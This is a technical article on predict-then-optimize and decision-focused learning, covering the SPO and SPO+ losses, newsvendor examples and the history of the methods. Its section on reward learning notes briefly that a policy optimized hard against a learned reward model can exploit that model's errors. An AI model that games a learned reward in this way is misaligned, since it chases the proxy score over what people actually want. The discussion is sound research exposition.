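# Decision-Focused Learning and Predict-then-Optimize as Precedents for Reward Learning

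## What is predict-then-optimize, and how can a better forecast give a worse decision?

Predict-then-optimize is a two-step way of making decisions under uncertainty. A statistical model first predicts unknown quantities, such as travel times, demand or asset returns. An optimization program then computes the best decision as though the predictions were exact. Vehicle routing, inventory planning and portfolio choice commonly work this way. Modelers usually fit the model for accuracy without considering the optimizer. In decision-focused learning, they fit it to improve the resulting decisions, even if its predictions become less accurate.

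The research spans operations research and machine learning and has no settled name. *A Survey of Contextual Optimization Methods for Decision-Making under Uncertainty* (Sadana, Chenreddy and colleagues, 2023) lists labels including prescriptive optimization, end-to-end learning and smart predict-then-optimize. The research is also relevant to training AI systems from human feedback, because developers fit a model that predicts what people want, then optimize a system to score well on that model.

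### From features to a decision

*Generalization Bounds in the Predict-then-Optimize Framework* (El Balghiti, Elmachtoub and colleagues, 2019) opens with the standard illustration, route choice. A model in a navigation app uses features such as the time of day and the weather to predict the travel time on every road segment. A shortest-path solver then uses the predicted times to choose a route. How good the route is depends on the true travel times, which are known only after the driver sets off.

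The simplest general form of this problem is contextual linear optimization, which Hu, Kallus and Mao (2020) define in *Fast Rates for Contextual Linear Optimization*. The decision-maker observes features x and must pick a decision w from a known set S, bounded by linear constraints, before knowing the cost vector c. The cost of the decision is c·w, the sum of each entry of w times its cost. For routes, w has a 1 for every road the driver takes and a 0 for the rest, and the constraints ensure that the chosen roads connect.

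Write ĉ for the predicted cost vector and w(ĉ) for the decision the solver returns when given ĉ. The decision loss is then

ℓ(ĉ, c) = c·w(ĉ) − c·w(c),

the true cost of the decision taken on the prediction, minus the cost of the best decision under the true costs. Elmachtoub and Grigas (2017), in *Smart "Predict, then Optimize"*, called it the SPO loss, after their title; many other papers call it regret.

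The model can be trained in two ways. Two-stage training fits ĉ to the observed costs using an ordinary accuracy measure such as squared error, and the solver is used only after the model is finished. Decision-focused training puts the solver inside the training loop. After each prediction, the program solves the optimization problem, scores the decision and adjusts the model to lower that score. *Decision-Focused Learning* (Mandi, Kotary and colleagues, 2023) sets the two procedures side by side, and they differ by a few lines of code. Decision-focused training is a bilevel optimization problem, meaning that its objective depends on the solution of a second, inner problem. It also takes a lot of computation, because the solver has to run for every training example on every pass through the data.

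### Four contexts and two routes

All this trouble would be pointless if more accurate predictions always led to better decisions. A small example shows that they need not.

A driver chooses between a route that always takes 10 minutes and a second route whose time depends on traffic. In traffic grades x = 0, 1, 2 and 3, the second route takes 8, 9, 11 and 28 minutes on average, so the driver should take it in grades 0 and 1 and avoid it in grades 2 and 3. If the model predicting this time has to be a straight line in x, least squares gives 4.7 + 6.2x. We can compare this with the much flatter line 7 + 2x.

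| Traffic grade x | True average cost | Better route | 4.7 + 6.2x | Route taken | 7 + 2x | Route taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | second | 4.7 | second | 7 | second |
| 1 | 9 | second | 10.9 | fixed | 9 | second |
| 2 | 11 | fixed | 17.1 | fixed | 11 | fixed |
| 3 | 28 | fixed | 23.3 | fixed | 13 | fixed |

The least-squares line has a total squared error of 73.8, the lowest any straight line can reach, but a driver who relies on it takes the wrong road in grade 1, for a regret of 1 minute. The flat line has zero regret, even though its squared error is 226, nearly all of it from grade 3, where its prediction is off by 15 minutes.

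The 28 causes the error by pulling the least-squares line up so steeply that it passes 10 before x reaches 1. Yet the driver should avoid the second route in grade 3 whether it takes 28 minutes or 12. With 12 in place of 28, least squares gives 7.9 + 1.4x, and every decision is right. Squared error puts the most weight on the largest misses, wherever they occur, while the decision depends only on which side of 10 the prediction falls. Any line that rises past 10 between x = 1 and x = 2 has zero regret, and most of these infinitely many lines are poor forecasts.

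The published examples have the same structure. *Decision-Focused Learning*, a tutorial by Liu (2026), also compares a fixed-cost route with an uncertain one, and the better-fitting line moves the switching point from about x = 1 to x = 4. In Elmachtoub and Grigas's version, both routes have uncertain costs and the model is fitted to 20 data points. The least-squares lines follow the curved data closely but cross in the wrong place. The lines fitted to the decision loss look nothing like the data, but they lead to no wrong choices on it.

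In each case a straight line can't fit the data exactly, because no line passes through 8, 9, 11 and 28. The model is misspecified, meaning that no model in the chosen class matches the process that produced the data. Any fit must therefore be wrong somewhere, and the loss function determines where. Given enough data, a model with a separate value for each traffic grade, fitted by least squares, would recover all four averages and never misroute anyone. Hu and colleagues proved that when the class does contain the true model, two-stage training can learn faster than decision-focused training. The case for decision-focused training therefore depends heavily on models being too simple to match the process that produced the data, as they usually are in practice.

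### The geometry of the decision loss

A linear cost over a set with flat sides always reaches its minimum at a corner, so the solver only needs to return one of finitely many decisions. The cost vectors for which a corner is optimal form that corner's normal cone. Together, the normal cones cover every possible cost vector and overlap only at their boundaries.

With two routes there are two corners, "take the fixed route" and "take the second", and two cones, separated by the line on which both routes cost the same. In grade 1 the true cost vector is (10, 9) and the least-squares prediction is (10, 10.9). The error is less than two minutes, but it puts the prediction in the wrong cone. In grade 3 the flat line predicts (10, 13) against a truth of (10, 28), but both are in the same cone, so the 15-minute error doesn't change the decision. Mandi and colleagues illustrate this with a buyer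 who can take only one of two items, worth 2.5 and 3. Predicting 1.5 and 3 leads to the right item and predicting 2.5 and 2 leads to the wrong one, although both predictions have a squared error of 1.

The decision loss is never negative. For a fixed true cost, it stays constant while the prediction moves within a cone, and it can jump when the prediction crosses a wall. Its gradient is therefore zero almost everywhere, so a neural network trained by following gradients gets no information about which way to move. For this reason, much of the field trains on a surrogate loss, an easier function that replaces the decision loss during training. The best known is SPO+, a convex function that is never smaller than the decision loss. The distance a prediction can move before the decision may change is called the distance to degeneracy, and it matters when choosing which data to collect.

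Multiplying the whole predicted cost vector by a positive number does not change the decision loss. If every predicted travel time doubles, the shortest route stays the shortest. This is guaranteed only when every entry is multiplied by the same number. In the running example, doubling only the second route's predicted time, from 7 minutes to 14, would make the driver take the other route.

When a prediction falls on a wall, two or more decisions tie for best, and the loss needs a rule for which one to count. Elmachtoub and Grigas point out that if it counted whichever tied decision turned out best, a model could get a perfect score by predicting a cost of zero for everything, since every decision would then be tied. Their definition counts the worst of the tied decisions instead. Liu fixes a tie-breaking rule in advance.

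Prediction error still puts a ceiling on the damage. Liu gives the short proof. Split the decision loss into two parts:

c·(w(ĉ) − w(c)) = (c − ĉ)·(w(ĉ) − w(c)) + ĉ·(w(ĉ) − w(c)).

The last term cannot be positive, because w(ĉ) is the cheapest decision under ĉ. The first term is at most the length of the prediction error times the distance between the two decisions, and that distance is at most the diameter of the feasible set. So

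ℓ(ĉ, c) ≤ (diameter of S) × (size of the prediction error).

For the two routes the diameter is √2, about 1.41. In grade 1 the least-squares line is off by 1.9, so the bound allows a loss of 2.7, and the actual loss is 1. In grade 3 the flat line is off by 15, so the bound allows a loss of 21.2, but the actual loss is 0. The bound guarantees that a perfect prediction gives a perfect decision. It also shows why accuracy is a reasonable aim when high accuracy is achievable. But it cannot rank two imperfect models, because any prediction in the right cone has zero loss, however large its error.

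The jumps also look less severe when averaged over many contexts. Hu and colleagues give a simple example in which the decision is a number between −1 and 1, and the true cost per unit, x, is spread evenly over the same range. The model predicts x − θ, a constant error of θ, so the decision is wrong only when x lies between 0 and θ. A small θ makes such contexts rare and also makes each mistake small, since the true cost there is close to zero. The average regret is θ²/2, so halving the error cuts the regret to a quarter. Ziliaskopoulos, Vinel and Smith (2026), in *The Curvature of Regret in Contextual Linear Optimization*, proved that regret generally scales with the square of the error for feasible sets with flat sides, provided the errors are small and the conditional mean costs vary smoothly across contexts. In simulations on a triangle, a pentagon and a cube, they measured exponents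 between 1.980 and 2.016, against a predicted 2.

Small prediction errors therefore cause less decision loss than the diameter bound suggests, which favors two-stage training when its predictions can get close to the true costs. The result does not apply to the line 7 + 2x, whose error is large, or to a world with only four traffic grades. It also does not help with training in any single context, where Liu notes that the expected loss is flat almost everywhere because random variation in the true costs does not move the prediction toward a boundary where the decision changes.

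### When one number per cost is enough

So far the model has predicted the average cost of each route, although individual trips vary. When the objective is linear, these averages are enough to find the route with the lowest expected cost. The expected cost of a decision w is the expectation of c·w given x, and because w does not vary with c, this equals the conditional mean of c multiplied by w. Two traffic conditions with the same mean costs therefore have the same best route, even if their spreads are very different.

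Suppose the second route in grade 1 takes either 4 or 14 minutes with equal chance, an average of 9. A driver with perfect foresight would take it on good days and the fixed 10-minute route on bad ones, averaging 7 minutes. Even with a perfect forecast of the mean, a driver who always takes the second route therefore has a regret of 2 minutes against foresight, which no model that uses only x can remove. A driver who always takes the fixed route has a regret of 3. The difference of 1 equals the decision loss measured against the mean cost vector, and Liu proves that this identity always holds. Researchers can therefore judge a model by its decisions under average costs and set the unavoidable regret aside.

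The argument fails when the objective is not linear. If the same driver has to catch a train in 12 minutes, the second route still has the shorter mean time, but taking it now means missing the train half the time. The driver needs to know the chance that a trip takes longer than 12 minutes. The textbook case is the newsvendor problem, in which a seller orders stock before knowing demand. With a unit ordering cost k and a cost p for each lost sale, the best order is the (p − k)/p quantile of demand. If k is 1, p is 4 and demand is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100, the seller should order 75. Ordering the mean, 50, raises the expected cost from 87.5 to 100.

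Here a single number is still enough, as long as it is the right quantile. But Liu reports counterexamples with several products in which no point forecast of demand leads to the best order, so the model has to predict a whole distribution.

When constraints are uncertain, a staffing plan that fits average demand may be impossible to carry out on many days. The decision loss is undefined for an impossible plan unless someone specifies what happens next and what it costs, so Mandi and colleagues leave uncertain constraints out of their survey. The expected cost also depends on when the decision is made. If the driver can check live traffic before choosing, the expected cost of a trip is 7, which cannot be calculated from the mean of 9. Most of the theory covers contextual linear optimization because it avoids all of these complications.

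### Rewards in place of costs

Many decisions come in sequences, where each choice affects the options that follow. Researchers usually model these as a Markov decision process (MDP). *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) defines an MDP as having states, actions, probabilities of moving between states under each action, a reward for each action in each state, and a discount factor that makes later rewards count for less. A policy gives the probability of each action in each state, and the aim is to find the policy with the highest expected discounted sum of rewards. For a language model, the prompt is the state and the response is the action.

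Often nobody can write down the reward, so developers learn a reward model, a function that scores behavior and stands in for what people want. In the standard procedure, annotators see two responses to the same prompt and mark the better one. The developers fit the reward model assuming that the chance an annotator prefers one response depends only on the difference between the two scores. They then train the policy to earn high scores. They usually penalize it for straying far from the original model, because strong optimization can exploit the reward model's mistakes.

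Learning a reward and then optimizing a policy for it is predict-then-optimize, except that it maximizes rewards instead of minimizing costs. The learned reward replaces the predicted costs, the planner or training algorithm replaces the solver, and the policy replaces the route. A policy's value is the sum of the rewards for each action in each state, weighted by the occupancy measure, which is the expected discounted number of times the policy takes that action in that state. This sum is linear in the rewards, so when the transition probabilities are known, planning in an MDP is a linear optimization problem with a known feasible set and an unknown objective. If the transition probabilities also need to be predicted, errors in them change the feasible set, and the problem becomes the harder one of optimizing under uncertain constraints.

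A driver eventually learns how long the trip took, but no one observes the true reward directly, so developers cannot simply compute the decision loss on their training data. They can instead measure predictive accuracy by checking how often a reward model agrees with held-out human choices.

A reward model's accuracy has proved an unreliable guide to the quality of the policy trained on it. In experiments for the benchmark *RewardBench 2* (2025), scores separated poor reward models from decent ones, but policies trained on reward models scoring from 49.8 to 68.5 came out about equally good. When the reward model and the policy had different base models, even a top score often brought no improvement. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) took the true reward and shrank the gaps between responses while keeping their order, so its accuracy stayed perfect. Policies trained on this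 altered reward did worse than policies trained on less accurate reward models. An exact solver would have picked the same best response under either version of the true reward, but these policies learned by gradient steps, which also depend on the size of the gaps.

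## Where did the idea of estimating for the decision come from?

Researchers in economic forecasting, neural networks, inventory management and control each developed a version of decision-focused training while working on different problems. Several of them had the main idea well before 2017, when the current names began to appear.

### Lopsided costs and the sign of a return

The earliest source is in economics. Granger's *Prediction with a Generalized Cost of Error Function*, published in 1969 and reprinted in 2001, starts from the fact that the cost of an error in a business forecast is rarely proportional to the error's square and often depends on its direction too. Suppose running short of stock costs a shop three times as much per unit as having stock left over. The best forecast to act on is the 75th percentile of demand, which is the mean plus 0.67 standard deviations if demand is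 normally distributed with a constant spread. Granger suggested adding a constant of this kind to the ordinary forecast, as a useful though generally suboptimal fix.

This changes the forecast only after the model has been fitted. By 1993 Granger was arguing that a criterion used to judge forecasts "should also be used at the estimation stage", as Skouras (1998) quotes him in *Risk Neutral Forecasting*. Skouras applied this idea to an investor who cares only about the average return, and so buys an asset when the forecast return is positive and bets against it when the forecast is negative. Any forecast with the same sign as the true mean return is optimal for this investor. In the terms of the previous section, there are two normal cones that meet at zero.

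Getting the sign right most often is a different goal from minimizing the investor's loss. In Skouras's example, an asset gains 10% one time in five and loses 0.1% the rest of the time. A negative forecast has the right sign 80% of the time, but it makes the investor bet against an asset that gains 1.9% on average. The investor's loss changes only when a forecast changes sign, so Skouras had to design a special search algorithm to minimize it.

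### Training a network on profit

Bengio's *Using a Financial Training Criterion Rather than a Prediction Criterion* (1998, first published in 1997) got around this difficulty by making the decision rule smooth. A small neural network scored each stock, and a trading rule turned the scores and the current holdings into a new portfolio.

Bengio argues for training the two parts together. Separate training stops when no small change in the network's weights reduces its squared error. At that point, profit usually still has a nonzero gradient with respect to those weights, so a small step along that gradient raises profit. This gain is guaranteed only on the training data and has to be tested on new data.

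The test used monthly data on 35 large Canadian companies from December 1984 to February 1995. One network with about three hidden units handled all the stocks, using two economic indicators and three company-specific measures. Buying or selling a stock cost 1% of the amount traded. Bengio trained the network on the earliest months, tested it on a later 18-month period, and repeated this with longer training periods until the tests covered six years.

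At first, the network learned to predict returns over the next three months by minimizing squared error. A hand-tuned rule then labeled each stock good, neutral or bad, sold part of the bad holdings and bought good stocks with the money. During training, the squared error kept falling, but profits sometimes rose and sometimes fell. Bengio then replaced the labels with smooth scores for how good or bad each stock was, so that gradients could pass through the trading rule into the network. He trained the network and the rule's nine parameters together to maximize the portfolio's growth after trading costs.

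| Method | Yearly return over the six test years |
|---|---|
| Buy all 35 stocks equally and hold | 6.8% |
| Network trained on squared error, hand-tuned rule | 9.7% |
| Network and smooth rule trained on profit | 14.2% |

The two trained systems differ by 4.5 points, with standard deviations of 1.2 and 1.6 points over ten runs from different starting weights. But they also used different trading rules, one chosen by judgment and the other learned, so the comparison can't show how much of the gain came from changing the network's training criterion. The ten runs share a single market history, so their spread is weak evidence of how the method would do in other markets. Bengio found a smaller gain on artificial data, where the return in excess of buying and holding rose from 4.6% to 6.9%.

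Bengio cited earlier work on training a predictor through a later step. In speech recognition work from 1991, researchers trained networks through a dynamic-programming step so that the whole system would correctly recognize and divide up sequences of sounds.

### The best order from a few observations

In *A practical inventory control policy using operational statistics*, Liyanage and Shanthikumar (2005) showed that the seller in the newsvendor problem can estimate well and still not decide well, even when the model family is exactly right. In Bengio's case, the failure of squared error could be blamed on the model, because his network was a crude model of a noisy market.

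Suppose the seller buys each unit for c and sells it for p, and unsold units are worthless. Demand is exponential with mean θ, so the chance that it exceeds x is e^(−x/θ). The expected profit from ordering x units is

pθ(1 − e^(−x/θ)) − cx.

The seller should keep adding units until the expected revenue from one more, p·e^(−x/θ), falls to the unit cost c. This gives an order of θ ln(p/c).

The seller doesn't know θ, but has n past observations of demand, whose average is D̄. This sample mean is both an unbiased estimate and the maximum-likelihood estimate of θ. In the plug-in approach, the seller treats it as the true mean and orders D̄ ln(p/c).

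Now let the seller order zD̄ and choose the multiplier z for profit. Expected profit has to be averaged over the samples the seller might have seen as well as over future demand. For independent exponential observations, the average of e^(−zD̄/θ) is (n/(n + z))^n, so expected profit is

θ[p(1 − (n/(n + z))^n) − cz].

The unknown θ only scales the whole expression, so the same z is best whatever the true mean is. Setting the derivative to zero gives p(n/(n + z))^(n+1) = c, and therefore

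z = n[(p/c)^(1/(n+1)) − 1].

When p/c = 4, the plug-in multiplier is ln 4, or 1.386, for any number of observations. The table compares it with the best multiplier. Profits are in units of c times mean demand.

| Past observations | Best multiplier | Profit with plug-in order | Profit with best multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.000 | 0.937 | 1.000 |
| 2 | 1.175 | 1.218 | 1.238 |
| 5 | 1.300 | 1.437 | 1.440 |
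| 10 | 1.343 | 1.522 | 1.523 |

A seller who knew the true mean would earn 1.614. With one observation, the better order raises expected profit by almost 7%, but with ten the gain is less than 0.1%. Most of what the seller loses by not knowing the mean can be recovered only with more data.

The plug-in order is too large here because the multiplier has its biggest effect when the sample mean is high, which is when the seller is already likely to order too much. Reducing the multiplier saves more on those large orders than it loses on the small ones. When the profit margin is very large, lost sales matter more, and the best multiplier is larger than the plug-in multiplier. With one observation, this happens when p/c exceeds about 12.3. At p/c = 100, the best multiplier is 9 and the plug-in multiplier is 4.6.

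We can also convert each order into an estimate of θ, using the mean that would lead a plug-in seller to place that order. With a single observation of 100 units, the best order at p/c = 4 corresponds to an estimated mean of 72, and the best order at p/c = 100 corresponds to 195. The data and the model are the same in both cases, and the unbiased estimate is 100. The best estimate for a decision therefore depends on the decision's payoffs, even when the model family contains the true distribution. This is a second reason for decision-focused training, in addition to the one in the previous section, where it helped because the models were too simple to fit the data.

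The problem comes from treating one estimate as exact, and a seller can fix it while still estimating first. Suppose the seller starts with a prior density for θ proportional to 1/θ², updates it on the data and averages the demand curve over the remaining uncertainty about θ. The chance that demand exceeds zD̄ is then (n/(n + z))^(n+1), and choosing z so that this chance equals c/p gives exactly the best multiplier above.

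Liyanage and Shanthikumar called their approach operational statistics. Their result extends to other families of distributions with an unknown scale. They left open how to find the best function of the data, which Chu, Shanthikumar and Shen (2008) showed in *Solving operational statistics via a Bayesian analysis*. Lu, Shanthikumar and Shen (2015), in *Technical note – operational statistics*, compared the approach with estimating first and found that its advantage grows as demand becomes more variable.

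### Mixing two sets of coefficients

Decision-focused training can also overfit small samples, because it fits directly to past decisions. In *Directed Regression*, Kao, Van Roy and Yan (2009) looked for a compromise for linear regressions that predict several quantities at once with shared coefficients, where the loss from a decision is quadratic and decisions are unconstrained.

One of their examples is an advertiser who must decide how many customers to reach in each of several classes. Each customer in a class brings in an uncertain revenue y, and reaching u of them costs γu², where γ is known and differs between classes. If the model predicts ŷ, the advertiser reaches ŷ/(2γ) customers, and the decision loss is (ŷ − y)²/(4γ), which is squared error with a different weight for each class. A prediction error of a given size causes the largest loss where customers are cheapest to reach,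 because the advertiser reaches more customers there for the same forecast. The loss is also smooth and convex, without the jumps found in route choice.

Ordinary least squares ignores these weights. Empirical optimization picks the coefficients that would have given the lowest decision cost on the training data. Directed regression computes both sets of coefficients and takes a weighted average. It chooses λ, the weight on empirical optimization, by testing on held-out data.

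Kao and colleagues proved that a mixture of this form is optimal in a model where the regression lacks some relevant features. The best weight is

λ = 1/(1 + σ_w²/(Nσ_ε²)),

where N is the number of training examples, σ_w measures the noise and σ_ε measures the influence of the missing features. If no features are missing, λ is 0 and least squares is best. If the noise has a standard deviation of 5 and σ_ε is 1, then 25 examples give equal weight to both sets of coefficients, and 100 examples put 80% of the weight on empirical optimization. Least squares is biased when features are missing, but its coefficients vary less from sample to sample, and more data makes that stability less valuable.

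In simulations with 50 of 60 relevant features and 20 training examples, least squares and empirical optimization each had about 20% more excess loss than the mixture. Least squares did as well as the mixture when the samples were very small or all 60 features were available, and empirical optimization caught up as the data grew. The simulated data came from a process much like the one in the theory, so these results illustrate the tradeoff but don't show how often it matters in practice. *Directed Time Series Regression for Control* (Kao and Van Roy, 2012) later applied the method to a controller that plans as though its estimated model were exact. In a simulated task of balancing an inverted pendulum, the mixture performed better than either method it combines.

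### Prescriptions from data

In operations research, much of the interest came from the growing amount of data companies could use to make decisions. Bertsimas and Kallus (2014), in *From Predictive to Prescriptive Analytics*, proposed learning which past cases most resemble the present one. A nearest-neighbor method or a decision tree gives each past case a weight, and the optimizer picks the decision with the lowest weighted average cost over those cases. The optimizer can then account for the whole range of possible outcomes, which matters in problems where the average outcome is not enough to choose well, such as the newsvendor problem. But the weights come from ordinary prediction methods trained without the optimizer. Elmachtoub and Grigas point out that the approach differs from standard predict-then-optimize only when the objective is nonlinear in the unknown quantity.

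Bertsimas and Kallus also introduced the coefficient of prescriptiveness, which measures how much the data help a decision. It is modeled on R², the share of variation that a regression explains. A score of 0 means the decisions perform only as well on average as the best single decision made without the features, and 1 means they perform as well as decisions made with perfect foresight.

The two measures can differ widely, as in the route example from the previous section. Suppose the four traffic grades are equally common and every trip takes exactly its average time. A driver who always takes the fixed route averages 10 minutes, and one with perfect foresight averages 9.25. The least-squares line has an R² of 0.72, and a driver who uses it averages 9.5 minutes, which gives a coefficient of prescriptiveness of 0.67. The flatter line has a coefficient of prescriptiveness of 1 despite an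 R² of only 0.15.

Later researchers used the coefficient to compare methods in inventory management, energy trading and route choice. *Robust Data-driven Prescriptiveness Optimization* (2023) proposes training directly to maximize a version of the coefficient that guards against errors in the estimated distribution. Without that safeguard, maximizing the coefficient is the same as minimizing expected cost, because the two reference costs are fixed.

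Ban and Rudin (2019) removed the forecast in *The Big Data Newsvendor*, first circulated in 2014. Their main method makes the order quantity a linear function of features such as the weather and the day of the week, and chooses the coefficients that would have given the lowest total cost on past data. This is equivalent to quantile regression, which fits a chosen percentile of demand instead of its mean. They also proposed a method that weights past cases by their similarity to the present one.

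They tested both on nurse staffing in the emergency room of a large UK teaching hospital. Compared with choosing staffing levels from past demand on the same day of the week, the best version of the linear method cut costs on new data by 23%, or £44,219 a year, and the best similarity method cut them by 24%. Both methods used more information than that benchmark, so some of the savings may come from the extra information rather than from skipping the forecast. Elmachtoub and Grigas also note that it is unclear how to apply this approach to decisions with constraints, since a formula that predicts decisions directly may predict one that is impossible to carry out.

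### One field with several names

Elmachtoub and Grigas introduced smart predict-then-optimize in 2017 and called directed regression perhaps the most closely related earlier work. Their main addition to it was to allow constraints, which bring in the corners, ties and jumps described in the previous section. In the same year, Donti and co-authors trained predictors through constrained optimization problems, an approach they called task-based end-to-end learning.

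Sadana and colleagues later sorted these approaches by what each one learns. They call decision-focused training "integrated learning and optimization" and trace the idea to Bengio. They classify operational statistics and the Ban and Rudin approach as "decision rule optimization", because both go straight from data to a decision. They note that reinforcement learning researchers were already doing something similar with policy gradient methods, which adjust a policy directly to raise its reward. They call two-stage training "sequential learning and optimization" and credit Bertsimas and Kallus with formalizing it.

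## How does the smart predict-then-optimize loss work, and what is proved about it?

Because the decision loss is flat between its jumps, Elmachtoub and Grigas trained on the convex surrogate SPO+ instead. They derived it from the decision loss in three steps, none of which lowers its value.

### Three steps from the decision loss to SPO+

The function z(c) = c·w(c) gives the lowest cost of any decision in S under the cost vector c. Because the decision loss counts the worst of any tied decisions, computing it means maximizing the true cost over all decisions in S whose predicted cost is z(ĉ), then subtracting z(c).

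The first step turns the condition on predicted cost into a penalty. Any decision in S is now allowed, but it pays α for each unit by which its predicted cost exceeds z(ĉ):

ℓ(ĉ, c) ≤ max over w in S of {c·w − α(ĉ·w − z(ĉ))} − z(c).

The decisions that were allowed before are still allowed and incur no penalty, so the right-hand side can't be smaller than the decision loss. This is the Lagrangian dual form of the problem, with α as the multiplier. Elmachtoub and Grigas proved that the right-hand side never increases as α grows and approaches the decision loss. If S is a polyhedron, the two are equal at some finite α.

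The second step fixes α at 2 for every training example. This can raise the value, but α only multiplies the prediction, so scaling up the predictions makes up for a small α without changing the decisions.

The third step removes the term 2z(ĉ), which is concave and keeps the expression from being convex. The truly optimal decision w(c) is one of the decisions available under the prediction, so its predicted cost ĉ·w(c) is at least z(ĉ). Putting ĉ·w(c) in place of z(ĉ) gives

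SPO+(ĉ, c) = max over w in S of {(c − 2ĉ)·w} + 2ĉ·w(c) − z(c).

The first term is a maximum of linear functions of ĉ, the second is linear and the third is constant, so the sum is convex in ĉ.

*Risk Guarantees for End-to-End Prediction and Optimization Processes* (Ho-Nguyen and Kılınc-Karzan, 2020) gives an identity that makes the formula simpler to interpret. SPO+ is the decision loss of w(c), the best decision for the true costs c, when the costs are replaced by 2ĉ − c. The vector 2ĉ − c is the reflection of c through the prediction ĉ. SPO+ is zero if w(c) is also optimal for 2ĉ − c.

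### Two routes with true costs of 4 and 5

Suppose two routes have true costs (4, 5). The prediction (5, 4.5) is close but ranks the routes in the wrong order, so the driver takes the second route and incurs a cost of 5 instead of 4, an SPO loss of 1. Reflecting the true costs through the prediction gives 2(5, 4.5) − (4, 5) = (6, 4). SPO+ is the cost of the truly best route minus the lowest route cost, both measured under these reflected costs, which is 6 − 4 = 2.

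To reduce the loss, a training program needs a subgradient, which gives the slope of a convex function and is still defined where the function has a kink. For SPO+ one subgradient is

2(w(c) − w(2ĉ − c)).

Here w(c) is (1, 0) and w(6, 4) is (0, 1), so the subgradient is (2, −2). Moving against it lowers the predicted cost of the first route and raises that of the second. A step of size 0.25 changes the prediction to (4.5, 5), which ranks the routes correctly and has zero SPO+ loss.

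| Prediction | Squared error | Decision loss | SPO+ loss | Subgradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (5, 4.5) | 1.25 | 1 | 2 | (2, −2) |
| (4.4, 4.6) | 0.32 | 0 | 0.6 | (2, −2) |
| (8, 12) | 65 | 0 | 0 | (0, 0) |

The prediction (8, 12) is far too high for both routes, but both of its losses are zero, so training does not correct it. The prediction (4.4, 4.6) is much more accurate and also leads to the right route, yet its SPO+ loss is 0.6. This loss comes entirely from fixing α at 2, since any α of 5 or more would have given zero. For (5, 4.5), the extra loss of 1 comes entirely from the third step.

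Suppose there are two routes, and the better one costs t less than the other. If the model predicts that it costs g less, then SPO+ = max(0, t − 2g). The loss is zero when the predicted gap is at least half the true gap, so SPO+ requires a safety margin that the decision loss does not.

That margin matters in the earlier example with four traffic grades, where one route always takes 10 minutes and a straight line predicts the second route's time. The table shows each loss summed over the four grades.

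| Line | Squared error | Decision loss | SPO+ loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.7 + 6.2x (least squares) | 73.8 | 1 | 2.8 |
| 7 + 2x | 226 | 0 | 12 |
| 4.75 + 4.75x | 102.4 | 0 | 0 |

SPO+ ranks the first two lines in the wrong order, because in grade 3 the flat line predicts a gap of 3 minutes when the true gap is 18, which gives it a loss of 12. Minimizing SPO+ still works here, because many lines, including the third, reach the lowest possible value of zero, and any line that does so makes no mistakes.

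If a model makes every training decision correctly and without ties, multiplying its predictions by a large enough number brings its SPO+ loss to zero. If the model class allows this scaling, minimizing SPO+ therefore gives perfect decisions on the training data. When costs are noisy, usually no model gets every decision right, and the model with the lowest SPO+ loss may not have the lowest decision loss.

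### Training with SPO+

The program first solves for w(c) on every training example and stores the answers. Each time it uses an example, it predicts ĉ, calls the solver on 2ĉ − c, and computes the subgradient from this decision and the stored one. It then uses the chain rule to get the subgradient with respect to the model's parameters. For a linear model ĉ = Bx, this means multiplying the subgradient by the features x. After that first step, each pass through the data takes one solver call per example.

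Elmachtoub and Grigas suggest averaging over batches of 5 or 10 examples and shrinking the step size as one over the square root of the number of steps. For a linear model, the number of steps needed to get within ε of the lowest training loss then grows as 1/ε², so ten times the precision takes a hundred times as many steps. A neural network has no such guarantee, because SPO+ is convex in the predictions but not in the network's weights. Elmachtoub and Grigas also suggest tracking the true decision loss on held-out data and keeping the model that does best on it.

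This procedure only needs a solver that returns decisions, so it also works for integer programs. When the feasible set is a polytope with known constraints Aw ≥ b, there is an alternative without a training loop. By linear programming duality, the maximum inside SPO+ equals the minimum of a second linear program. Training a linear model then becomes a single minimization over B and one extra vector pᵢ for each of the n examples:

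minimize (1/n) Σᵢ [−b·pᵢ + 2(Bxᵢ)·w(cᵢ) − z(cᵢ)]

subject to Aᵀpᵢ = 2Bxᵢ − cᵢ and pᵢ ≥ 0 for every i.

This is a linear program, so a standard solver can find its exact optimum. Adding a penalty on the absolute sizes of the coefficients keeps it linear, and adding one on their squares makes it a quadratic program. But 1,000 examples and 100 constraints add 100,000 extra variables, so the step-by-step method is better suited to large datasets.

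### Binary classification as a special case

Suppose the true cost c is a label, either −1 or +1, and the decision w is a number between −1/2 and 1/2. The best decision is −1/2 when c is +1 and 1/2 when c is −1. The decision loss is 0 if the prediction has the same sign as the label and 1 otherwise, which makes it the 0-1 loss used to count a classifier's mistakes.

In the same setting, SPO+ equals max(0, 1 − 2cĉ). This is the hinge loss, which support vector machines minimize, applied to twice the prediction. Elmachtoub and Grigas's proof leaves out the 2, which only changes the scale of ĉ. The two-route formula max(0, t − 2g) has the same shape, with the true gap t in place of 1, so the required margin grows with the true gap.

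The connection gives a second reason to use a surrogate. The decision loss includes the 0-1 loss as a special case, so minimizing it is at least as hard as minimizing the 0-1 loss, which is NP-hard in many cases. Statisticians had also already worked out when minimizing the hinge loss leads to the fewest mistakes, which suggests trying to prove a similar result for SPO+.

### When minimizing SPO+ gives the best decisions

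A surrogate is Fisher consistent if, with unlimited data and no restriction on the model, minimizing it also minimizes the loss it replaces. Without restrictions, the model can choose its prediction separately in each context, so it's enough to look at one context at a time. Elmachtoub and Grigas proved that SPO+ is consistent when four conditions hold in each context:

- The cost vector has a continuous distribution, with positive density everywhere.
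- The distribution is symmetric about its mean, so that costs are as likely to be a given amount above the mean as below it in any direction.
- Exactly one decision is optimal under the mean costs.
- The feasible set contains more than one decision.

Under these conditions the mean cost vector c̄ is the only prediction that minimizes expected SPO+ loss. The main step of the proof is to show that the expected subgradient is zero at c̄. At any prediction ĉ, the expected subgradient is twice the difference between the average of w(c) and the average of w(2ĉ − c). When ĉ is the mean, 2ĉ − c is the reflection of c through the mean, so by symmetry it has the same distribution as c and the two averages are equal.

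This is also why Elmachtoub and Grigas set α = 2. With α = 1, the same argument puts a minimizer at twice the mean, which leads to the same decision. *Integrated Learning and Robust Optimization* (2026) includes a consistency theorem for α = 1 on feasible sets with flat sides. For a robust version of the problem, where scale matters, it gives an example where consistency fails even though the distribution is continuous and symmetric.

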